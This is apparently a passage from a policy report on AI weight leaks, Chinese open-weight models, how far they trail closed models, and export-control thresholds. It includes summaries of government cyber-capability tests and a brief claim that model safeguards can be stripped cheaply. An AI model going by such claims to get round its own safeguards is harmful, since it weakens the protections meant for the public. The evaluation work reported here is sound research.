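The torrent made LLaMA available to anyone with the hardware and skill to run it. At first that excluded most people. The Verge stressed that LLaMA was a raw model, not a chatbot, and Stella Biderman, who directed the research group EleutherAI, called its computing demands the "number one constraint" on using it.

The hardware requirements for the smaller versions fell quickly. Even the smallest needed almost 30 gigabytes of graphics memory as Meta had released it. Within days, users had reduced this enough to run it on a single RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card, and one developer ran it on an ordinary desktop processor at several words a second. Presser found that the default settings in Meta's code made the output repetitive, and posted better ones.

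Researchers soon built new models on LLaMA. A Stanford team made Alpaca by fine-tuning the smallest version to follow instructions. By 19 April, Willison (2023) was testing LLaVA, which could discuss images. It combined an existing vision model with Vicuna, another LLaMA derivative.

Some of these models would probably have appeared without the leak, because university teams were the kind of applicant Meta meant to approve and the licence let them create derivative works for research. The leak made the largest difference to hobbyists, to people whose applications Meta had refused or not yet read, and to anyone who did not want to give Meta their name.

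The leak made less difference to businesses. Zuckerberg said in a podcast interview before the Llama 2 release that reputable companies had generally respected the ban on commercial use. Their lawyers would have been right to worry, since a model's owner can still sue for copyright infringement even if the model counts as published under export law. Companies that wanted to sell products built on Meta's weights had to wait for Llama 2 in July.

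There was little early evidence of harm. When the news broke, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", but Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote around the same time that they knew of no documented cases of malicious use of language models. Three months later, the senators' examples of how people had used LLaMA were automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and an Alpaca demonstration that Stanford took down because it gave incorrect and troubling answers. The senators also noted that LLaMA would write a message impersonating someone's son to ask for money, while ChatGPT refused. Much of the feared misuse would have been hard to trace to a particular model, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that the leak was harmless.

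### The effect on Meta's later choices

Observers disagree about whether the leak pushed Meta towards openness. The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* credits the "half-published, half-leaked" LLaMA with starting an open-source movement in language models. The order of events is consistent with the leak undermining Meta's restrictions and the company then abandoning them.

Meta's statements conflict with the simplest version of that story, because the company did not present the leak as a reason to close its models or to open them further. Immediately after the leak, a spokesperson told Vice that "the current release strategy allows us to balance responsibility and openness" (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reports that the company also said it would not discontinue its open research practices.

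Meta's commercial reasons for openness also predated the leak. LeCun had made the case to Zuckerberg in the weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and the researchers who built LLaMA had wanted to release it as open source from the start. When Llama 2 came out, Zuckerberg gave a similar reason, saying that open source "enables many more developers to build with new technology" (Fortune, 2023).

The leak may still have strengthened that case by showing what outside developers would do with the weights. In the podcast interview, Zuckerberg said that one volunteer project had made LLaMA efficient enough for Meta to run its own versions with far less computing power. He also played down the risk, pointing out that Meta's models were much smaller than those of Google and OpenAI. Experience with the leaked weights would have made both points easier to defend inside the company. Without Meta's internal records,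 it is impossible to tell how much this mattered.

Meta kept some restrictions when it released Llama 2. Its *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* allowed people to pass the weights on if they attached the agreement and an attribution notice. But companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, and nobody could use Llama 2 to improve a competing language model. Meta had stopped trying to choose every user, but it still kept its largest rivals from benefiting freely.

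Biderman feared the opposite effect, telling The Verge that other releases would become harder if recipients betrayed a company that had shared its model in good faith. Meta instead shared its next model more widely. Other companies may have pulled back unnoticed, since they rarely announce a decision not to offer weights to researchers. A leak could therefore make some developers more open and others more secretive.

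### Other leaks

The clearest later case involves Mistral, a French AI company. VentureBeat reports that around 28 January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and that a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model built on Llama 2 and blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers".

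The leaked copy carried a watermark to help trace it. It was also quantised, meaning its weights were rounded to less precise numbers so that it could run on cheaper hardware. Even so, according to The Decoder, it equalled or beat Mistral's best open-weight model in most early user tests. With about 70 billion parameters, it would have needed about 240 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, so it too would have been far below the 2025 threshold.

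Mistral reacted more mildly than Meta. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and did not demand the file's removal. An owner who responds like this would find it hard to argue later that the weights were still restricted. Mistral had little to protect, because the model was old and the company said it had made good progress since. A developer in that position might welcome the publicity, and some users did speculate at first that Mistral had leaked the model itself. Mensch's account contradicts this, but if a rule treats leaks and authorised releases differently, officials may not be able to tell which one they are dealing with.

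Several incidents in 2026 involved something other than weights. In March, Anthropic accidentally exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). In April, a group of users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos model by guessing its location (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). The headline calls this a leak, but access to a hosted model does not give users its weights. The packaging error is more relevant because the same kind of mistake could unintentionally put weights on a public server.

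Competitors can also copy much of what a model does without stealing it, by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. A company able to do this has less need for a leaker. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. Publishing a distilled copy would not make the original "published", but it could raise a floating threshold if the copy became the best published model.

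Confirmed public leaks of well-known developers' weights therefore seem to be rare. The count is a poor measure of theft, because a government or criminal group that stole weights would usually want to keep them private. It is also low partly because most leading developers do not send their best models to thousands of outsiders. The source of the LLaMA leak was probably an approved recipient, and the source of the Mistral leak was a customer's employee. Two cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that the number of people with a copy matters more than any legal reward for posting it. Because these leaks happened when there was no export control on weights to escape, a leak soon after a new control took effect would be poor evidence that the control had caused it.

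## Foreign developers: DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi

Unlike leakers, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish their own weights, and US export law does not stop them. Most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese. If a US rule lifted export controls on closed models whenever an equally good model became public, these companies would largely decide when the controls ended.

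### The main releases

| Weights published | Model | Developer | Notable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | High quality for little training compute |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Reasoning model built on V3 that drew worldwide attention |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba | Many sizes and 119 languages |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Best Chinese model of its time, but few downloads |
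| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Strong results at a low price |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, formerly Zhipu | Probably the best open-weight model of its time |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion weights |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Close to the best closed models on some tests |

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) described it as the largest open-weight model to date. Moonshot then launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and had put its weights on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek has released V4.1-Flash. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters,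 in July and promised to publish it.

### How far they trail closed models

Evaluators usually express the gap as the time from a closed model's release to the release of an open-weight model of similar ability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier.

CAISI (2026) borrowed its method from the scoring of exams. Each model has a capability *θ* and each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

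*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimated capability and difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting five fields equally: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On this scale V4 Pro scored 800, against 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were therefore more than ten times V4 Pro's. V4 Pro's closest match was GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

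In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which suggested a lag of only about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference between this figure and CAISI's estimate. In one mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI's estimate is probably the better guide to general ability, because developers can't train on a test they have never seen and CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results. However, the estimate averages five fields and excludes any stronger models that US companies had not released.

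The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured cyber skills alone and found a shorter lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

UK AISI used two kinds of test. The first was 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not show that a model could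 break into a well-guarded company. The institute made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, and may have slightly underestimated them.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found much the same lag in cyber skills, about four months, but a longer lag of about six months overall. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test.

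UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not say how many months Kimi K3 lags behind US models. In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing, which the best models did in about half. The assessment covers only cyber skills, and its overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based on those 41 tasks.

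| Evaluator | Model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
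| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Nearly 7 months |

UK AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in cyber ability that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April 2026. In September, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. That would be a lag of about five months. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier on an index of cyber tests and estimates a slightly longer lag.

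Estimates of the general lag vary more. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes its figure from Mozilla. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. The lag almost vanished in October on a popular index from the evaluator Artificial Analysis. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model scored 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at 53.

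### How long a control would last

Suppose the US government required a licence to export the weights of any closed model better than every published one. A leading closed model would then stay under control for roughly as long as published models took to match it.

The exact time would also depend on how often developers publish. If each new open-weight model is six months behind the frontier and one appears every three months, a closed model would be decontrolled six to nine months after release. The wait would be six months if an open-weight model came out as soon as the lag had passed, and nearly nine if one had come out just before then. A company that finishes training two months before release would need a licence for those two months as well. A closed model that is already behind the frontier at release would be decontrolled sooner, or immediately.

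UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. An export control helps preserve that time by keeping foreign buyers from getting copies of the closed weights, though it doesn't create it. A six-month lag may be enough to patch known flaws in widely used software, but it seems short for hospitals or water companies that replace their systems every ten years.

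Which closed models were decontrolled would depend heavily on the tests officials used. If they had compared models by the Artificial Analysis index, the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have decontrolled GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at once. Yet *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by Moonshot's own account, K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models at exploiting software flaws. A rule based on average scores could therefore lift controls on a closed model that is more dangerous than any public one.

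Distillation makes such a rule partly circular, because a US company's hosted model could help a Chinese developer build the open-weight model that later ends the control on the US company's weights. The House committees argue that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models through distillation. Better defences against distillation would keep the weights controlled for longer without any change to the rule.

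### Operations or capability: the case of DeepSeek V3

The lag is a guide to the length of control only if the rule compares models by capability. A rule that compares them by training compute can give the opposite result, as DeepSeek V3 shows.

V3 has 671 billion weights, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. DeepSeek's technical report gives 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token gives

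6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek trained V3 with about a thirtieth of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. Meta had used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, more than eleven times as many as DeepSeek, to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, whose weights were already public. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 still outperformed that model and was comparable to leading closed models of 2024.

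In early 2025, one simple rule could exempt closed models that were trained with no more operations than the largest published model, which would set the limit at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Another could exempt closed models that are no more capable than the best published model, assumed here to be V3.

| Closed model | Operations | Ability compared with V3 | Rule based on operations | Rule based on capability |
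|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained wastefully | 10^26 | Slightly worse | Licence needed | Exempt |
| Trained by an efficient private method | 10^25 | Much better | Exempt | Licence needed |

DeepSeek-V3's release would have raised the capability limit to the level of leading closed models, but left the operations limit unchanged because V3 took so little compute to train.

The AI Diffusion Rule's threshold, the number of operations needed to match the best published model, would not have changed either. As with LLaMA, the developer had described its method and used far less compute than the rule's minimum. The same is true of the largest Qwen3 model, which has 22 billion active weights and took about 4.8 × 10^24 operations to train on 36 trillion tokens. Chinese developers could therefore have matched closed models in capability without loosening the US control, provided that they trained efficiently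 and published their methods. Kimi K3 probably took more compute, but its total of 2.8 trillion weights isn't enough to tell whether it exceeded the minimum, because it too uses only some of them at a time.

A rule based on operations suits a government that wants to keep its controls, but it conflicts with BIS's reason for the exemption, which is that nobody would divert a closed model when a better one was free. By that reasoning the wasteful model in the table should be exempt, but the rule would keep it controlled.

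### Why the developers publish

These developers have strong commercial reasons to release open weights. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains how doing so helps a company short of chips. Demand for Kimi K3 was so high that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of the launch. Once the weights were public, other companies could run the model on their own hardware, so Moonshot's technology could spread further than its own servers allowed. Moonshot could still sell subscriptions and API access. Chan thinks that US chip controls make open weights more attractive but do not fully explain the preference for them.

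As a side effect, US chip controls may have encouraged releases that would weaken a control on model weights, if that control depended on what is publicly available.

Publication also builds a reputation and a base of users. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) cites official data showing more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. In the same article, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, says such models are becoming benchmarks for developers worldwide. But publishing a model doesn't guarantee many users. CAISI found that a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age.

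State policy also favours open release. According to the House committees, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds and subsidised computing help developers sustain heavy losses. The committees regard open release as a deliberate plan to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, while President Xi Jinping presents it as sharing. Neither account shows how far the government shapes any single release. A company as short of chips as Moonshot might publish its weights without official encouragement.

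There is no good evidence that any of these developers published a model to loosen a foreign control. DeepSeek released R1 a week after BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, but it had already published V3 in December, before the rule existed. Later releases, including Kimi K3, came after the US government withdrew its floating threshold.

A Chinese developer would also have gained little from raising the US threshold, since this would mainly have freed American closed models for export and helped the developer's competitors. CSIS identified one exception, in which a developer publishes weights trained on US-controlled chips to avoid needing US permission to export them. The commercial motives are enough to explain the releases without this motive.

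Moonshot treated other developers' releases as a reason for restraint when it prepared Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not go beyond what was freely available. Moonshot measured the effect with its own set of tasks, which ask a model to attack genuine flaws in software. A version that had kept the removed material in its training data solved 90.5 percent of them. The published version solved 81 percent, compared with the 85.7 percent Moonshot measured for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and 33.3 percent for Kimi K3.

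In effect, Moonshot applied a floating threshold to itself. The limit held back one dangerous skill, but it rises whenever a competitor publishes a stronger model, and it still allowed a very large increase over Kimi K3. Moonshot also did the testing itself. OpenAI had earlier compared its gpt-oss models with Chinese ones when it decided to release them.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, to China's catalogue of exports that are prohibited or need a licence. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the list includes core technologies of large language models and tools that find software flaws or generate malicious code.

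Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Other important large models would need an export licence. The ministry says the vast majority of AI technologies would remain freely exportable.

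Like the AI Diffusion Rule, the draft focuses on copies of models and does not restrict hosted access. A Chinese company could let foreigners use a model through an app, website or API without a licence, but it might need one to install a model with restricted technology on a foreign customer's machines.

The draft also excludes technology that is already public through open-source releases, academic papers or other means, so a model such as Kimi K3 would seem to be outside the controls. As the press describes it, the exclusion has no floating threshold, so an unpublished Alibaba model would not become exempt just because Moonshot had published a better one. Any company could, however, use a training method that Moonshot had described in a paper.

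China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) reports that eligible new open-source releases could get automatic licensing. Under US law, a developer needs no export licence to publish, but a Chinese developer with a restricted model might have to apply before its first release, even if approval were a formality.

That gives developers some reason to publish early. Anything already public when the revised catalogue takes effect stays outside it, while a later release may need officials to agree that it is eligible. Publishing early brings little benefit if licences are in fact granted automatically. The benefit is larger for a company that fears officials will narrow the terms or put its next model in the prohibited category.

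Such fears would have some basis. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that in July Chinese authorities discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. The talks included the companies' unreleased models.

Two things weaken the incentive. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, including transfers already under way, so officials can see at least some of what is leaving before the catalogue takes effect. A Chinese company that rushed to publish against the government's wishes would also risk much more than a licensing dispute, because the government has informal ways to punish it or stop the release. The incentive is therefore weaker than it would be for an American company facing a similar deadline.

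The draft does not seem to have hurried Moonshot into publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot launched the model a week after the draft appeared and published the weights before the consultation closed on 15 November. It had planned to publish them 12 days after launch, compared with 11 days for Kimi K3. One company is little evidence, however, and a developer that did rush would be unlikely to admit it.

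### Could Beijing set another country's threshold?

If China's government can decide which Chinese models become public, it could influence any foreign control that depends on the best published model. It could loosen the control by encouraging an early release or prolong it by blocking releases.

Alder, the hypothetical US company from earlier, might have a closed model that Chinese developers would normally match in six months. If Beijing stopped all open releases for a year just before the match, Alder could need a licence for about eighteen months instead of six, unless someone else published an equivalent. Alder could not shorten this period, and BIS could do so only by amending its rule. The threshold would not fall during the pause, because models already published would stay public.

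Beijing could move a foreign-availability threshold by stopping or encouraging open releases, but it would have little reason to do so. If it stopped them, Chinese companies would lose the foreign users that the state wants them to attract. This would burden American exporters only modestly, because they mostly sell hosted access rather than copies of weights. Encouraging a release would give those exporters more freedom. Beijing is more likely to move the threshold as a side effect of decisions it makes for other reasons, such as worry about cyberattacks.

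Even an accidental effect is a problem for the United States, because the time BIS wanted for studying each new generation of models would depend on Moonshot's schedule and on a catalogue written in Beijing. A US developer could also shorten that time by publishing a strong enough model, but US officials have authority over that company.

### US proposals on Chinese models

The voluntary framework of August 2026 leaves open-weight models alone, so the US government would need other means to restrict Chinese ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* describes several that officials have considered:

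- an executive order allowing US companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches
- adding developers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations subject to special licence requirements
- restrictions on Chinese models in supply chains
- an official advisory discouraging their use

In June 2026 a panel of US government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that as of October the government had not listed any of the developers over distillation either. Zhou describes the US response as a mix of procurement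 bans, technical defences by US companies and support for American open-weight models.

A listing would probably do little about weights that are already public. Zhipu was on the list in 2026 and still published GLM-5.2, which CAISI, a US government body, downloaded from Hugging Face to test. Listing mainly makes it harder for American firms to supply a company. It could hurt the developer's next model by cutting off chips or services, but it would not remove copies of the current one that people have already downloaded.

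The House committees argue for acting quickly. They compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees think models will be even harder to remove, because developers can adapt and rename them inside other products. Their investigation covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

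The committees also estimate that someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for a few thousand dollars of computing, and they cite public reports that an attacker used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach South Korean banks in the autumn. Their recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models companies are running, and penalizing illicit distillation.

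Keeping Chinese models out of American products may protect customers from hidden flaws or foreign influence. It does much less to prevent misuse, because an attacker abroad can download the same weights whatever rules apply to American companies.

Opponents of a ban differ about what should replace it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the government should abandon export controls that do not achieve their aims and preserve a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread. An article in Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push other countries towards Chinese models. This argument against restricting American releases could be right even if some limits on Chinese models made sense.

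A writer in Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models, foreign or domestic, but argues that a company should have to reduce its model's likely risks whether or not it publishes the weights. This requirement would remove one advantage of publishing. The US government would have trouble enforcing it against a developer in Beijing, but could more easily enforce it against American companies that host or sell the model.

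None of these measures would make Chinese weights unavailable under a decontrol rule. If US companies could no longer use Kimi K3, a buyer in Brazil could still download it, and a US developer could still cite it as a reason to decontrol a comparable closed model. The government could then be telling Americans that a model is too risky to use while treating it as an adequate substitute abroad. Those positions are compatible if the domestic restrictions address hidden flaws and the decontrol rule considers only capability. But a foreign bank that also worries about hidden flaws doesn't have a real substitute, so officials would have to decide whether a model counts as available to buyers who don't trust it.

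## First movers: release before restriction and release justified by earlier releases

Phil Zimmermann published the encryption program PGP in 1991 because the US Senate was considering a bill that might have led to a ban. A pre-emptive release like his only makes sense if the developer expects a restriction. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025 partly because comparable models were already public. A company can justify a release by comparing it with what others have published, even when no government is planning a rule.

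### PGP and Senate Bill 266

PGP, short for Pretty Good Privacy, let ordinary people encrypt their email. Zimmermann, a software consultant in Colorado, was still writing it when the Senate took up an anti-crime measure, Bill 266. *Why I Wrote PGP* quotes a clause in the bill expressing the sense of Congress that communications systems should "permit the government to obtain the plain text contents" of messages when the law authorised it. The clause was not binding, but Zimmermann feared that a binding version would force manufacturers to build backdoors into their products.

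In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) describes a race to release PGP before publishing such software became illegal, and presents the free release as an attempt to "preempt the possibility" of later suppression. Brookings' *How Joe Biden Accidentally Helped Us All E-Mail in Private* quotes a blunter statement of the same motive: "we knew we had to change the facts on the ground."

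Zimmermann missed five mortgage payments in the first half of 1991 while rushing to finish PGP, according to *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (Zimmermann, 2001). He also put aside some half-formed plans to build a business on the software. The first version ran only on MS-DOS and lacked a finished trust model, the system by which users decide whose keys to rely on. Version 2.0 added one fifteen months later, along with much better cryptography.

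A developer in this position is choosing between a rough release now and a better one later that may no longer be legal. If the rough version is worth *A*, the finished version is worth *B*, and the chance that the restriction arrives first is *q*, releasing early pays when

*A* > (1 − *q*)*B*.

If the rough version is worth 70 percent as much as the finished one, the developer should release early whenever *q*, the chance that the restriction arrives first, is above 30 percent. The threat of a restriction can prompt an early release even if the restriction never arrives. Zimmermann rushed to release PGP before the Senate clause could become law, but protests from civil liberties and industry groups defeated the clause shortly afterward. A developer who rushes to release model weights might leave the safety testing unfinished.

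Zimmermann almost did not release PGP. A week before the release, he learned of Privacy Enhanced Mail, a rival standard backed by several large companies, and briefly thought publishing might be futile. An available alternative can therefore discourage a release as well as excuse one, at least when the developer wants people to use the product.

### The investigation

PGP remained under export control after it was published. Encryption software was on the US Munitions List, and sending it abroad required a State Department licence, which was hard to get for strong encryption. Zimmermann gave the program to two friends to post. One of them, Kelly Goen, posted it on Usenet, a network of discussion groups, with the tag "US only", as Zimmermann had asked. The tag was only a request, though Zimmermann believed it controlled where the posting went. PGP soon spread around the world.

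Customs agents visited Zimmermann in February 1993 to ask about the "export" of PGP, according to Reason's *Code Blues* (1994). Philip Dubois, his lead defence lawyer, put the possible penalty at ten years in prison and a fine of one million dollars (*Dubois' correspondence*). In January 1996 the US Attorney in San Francisco declined to prosecute anyone over the 1991 posting and gave no reasons.

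In *News Release*, Dubois (1996) suggested several possible reasons why Zimmermann was not prosecuted. Zimmermann might not have broken the law, or the government might not have wanted to risk a ruling that posting software on an American site is not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. Dubois also warned that exporting encryption software was still illegal. The decision not to prosecute Zimmermann created no exemption for PGP or any other program.

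The present rule for published technology would have been more lenient toward PGP when it was posted, although regulators have since made special provision for encryption. Zimmermann did try to use the status of printed matter by having PGP's entire source code published as a book, which the MIT Press did in 1995. A reader could scan the code back into a computer. Zimmermann thought the government would find it politically difficult to forbid the export of a book found in libraries, and the State Department had already cleared another book that contained encryption code. This part of the story best fits the incentive claim, because Zimmermann chose a form of publication to avoid a control on the code.

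The 1991 release of PGP worked through politics instead. Zimmermann argued that a government would find strong encryption harder to criminalise once many people used it. By his account, the investigation helped because it made PGP famous. The US government largely gave up its encryption controls in 2000, but Zimmermann also credits years of public protest and industry pressure, and foreign competition was another cause. PGP may have hastened that decision, but its release did not automatically end the controls.

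Zimmermann's statements also show that public statements can be incomplete evidence of motive. Zimmermann (2021), in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, admits that he wanted PGP to spread all over the world and that he kept quiet about this during the investigation because it would have helped the prosecutor prove intent. In the preface he wrote in November 1994, while the investigation was still open, he freely admits to pre-empting a domestic law but makes no such admission about foreign users. A company that published weights to escape an export control would have the same reason to talk only about its lawful motives.

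### Was Stable Diffusion 1.5 a pre-emptive release?

Stability AI, a British company, released the image generator Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. Anyone could download it and switch off its filter for sexual images. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022) reports that on 22 September, Representative Anna Eshoo called on the National Security Advisor and the White House science office to restrict open-source models of this kind. She named export controls as one option.

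The next version, 1.5, came from Runway, a start-up whose researcher Patrick Esser had helped develop the model. Runway put the weights on Hugging Face in October, and the commit history of *stable-diffusion-v1-5* on the site includes changes dated 20 October. Stability AI asked for the weights to be removed. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread on the site, julien-c told users that Stability AI had described the model as a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face marked the ownership as disputed and invited both companies to explain themselves there.

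Runway's chief executive replied that version 1.5 continued research Runway's staff had published, that the existing open licence covered it, and that there had been no breach. He thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI then withdrew the request.

Many people in the thread had waited weeks for Stability AI to release the model. Several concluded from an article about the delay that Eshoo's letter had frightened the company into planning a censored version. If Runway believed this too, it might have published the model to get ahead of a restriction.

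The evidence for that is thin. Runway's statement mentions the company's mission but not regulation. A letter from one member of Congress is not a bill, and no agency had proposed a rule. Eshoo sent a second letter, about AI and biological risks, on 18 October, but DataGuidance reports that she announced it only on the 25th, after the release. Version 1.4 was already public, so people would have had access to image generators of this type even if 1.5 had stayed private. Runway also had an ordinary commercial reason to attach its name to the best-known open image model.

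If the release pre-empted anything, it was probably a decision by Stability AI. Two companies had the weights, and one published them while Stability AI hesitated. This is a two-party case of the unilateralist's curse, and it happened without any legal incentive to release early.

As with the leaked Mistral model, officials would have found it hard to tell a leak from an authorised release. For a short time, Stability AI called the file a leak while Runway called it a lawful release, and Hugging Face said it did not know of any agreement between them. Stability AI later described version 1.5, without complaint, as released by Runway.

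### GPT-2 and its replications

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it worried about misuse such as mass-produced fake news. It released the model in stages: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full version in November. OpenAI wanted to give researchers time to study each size before releasing the next.

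OpenAI had described its method, so other people could repeat the work. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a replication of the largest version in June, then decided against publishing it after talking to OpenAI and others. About two months later, in August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published their own model of the same size. They argued that their effort was not unique and that public models would help people detect machine-written text.

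In the Stable Diffusion thread, one commenter recalled that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 until somebody else replicated and released it. OpenAI did publish the full model about two and a half months after Gokaslan and Cohen released their replication. But it had intended from the start to move to larger versions, and had already published the first three sizes. In November it also reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The replications weakened the case for waiting longer, but it's hard to show that they did much more.

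Some developers still release models in stages. Tse and colleagues report that when Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in 2026, vetted security partners tested the model first, then more users got access through an API, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A developer learns something at each stage. The delay also protects the public, but only until someone else publishes an equivalent model.

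### Marginal risk

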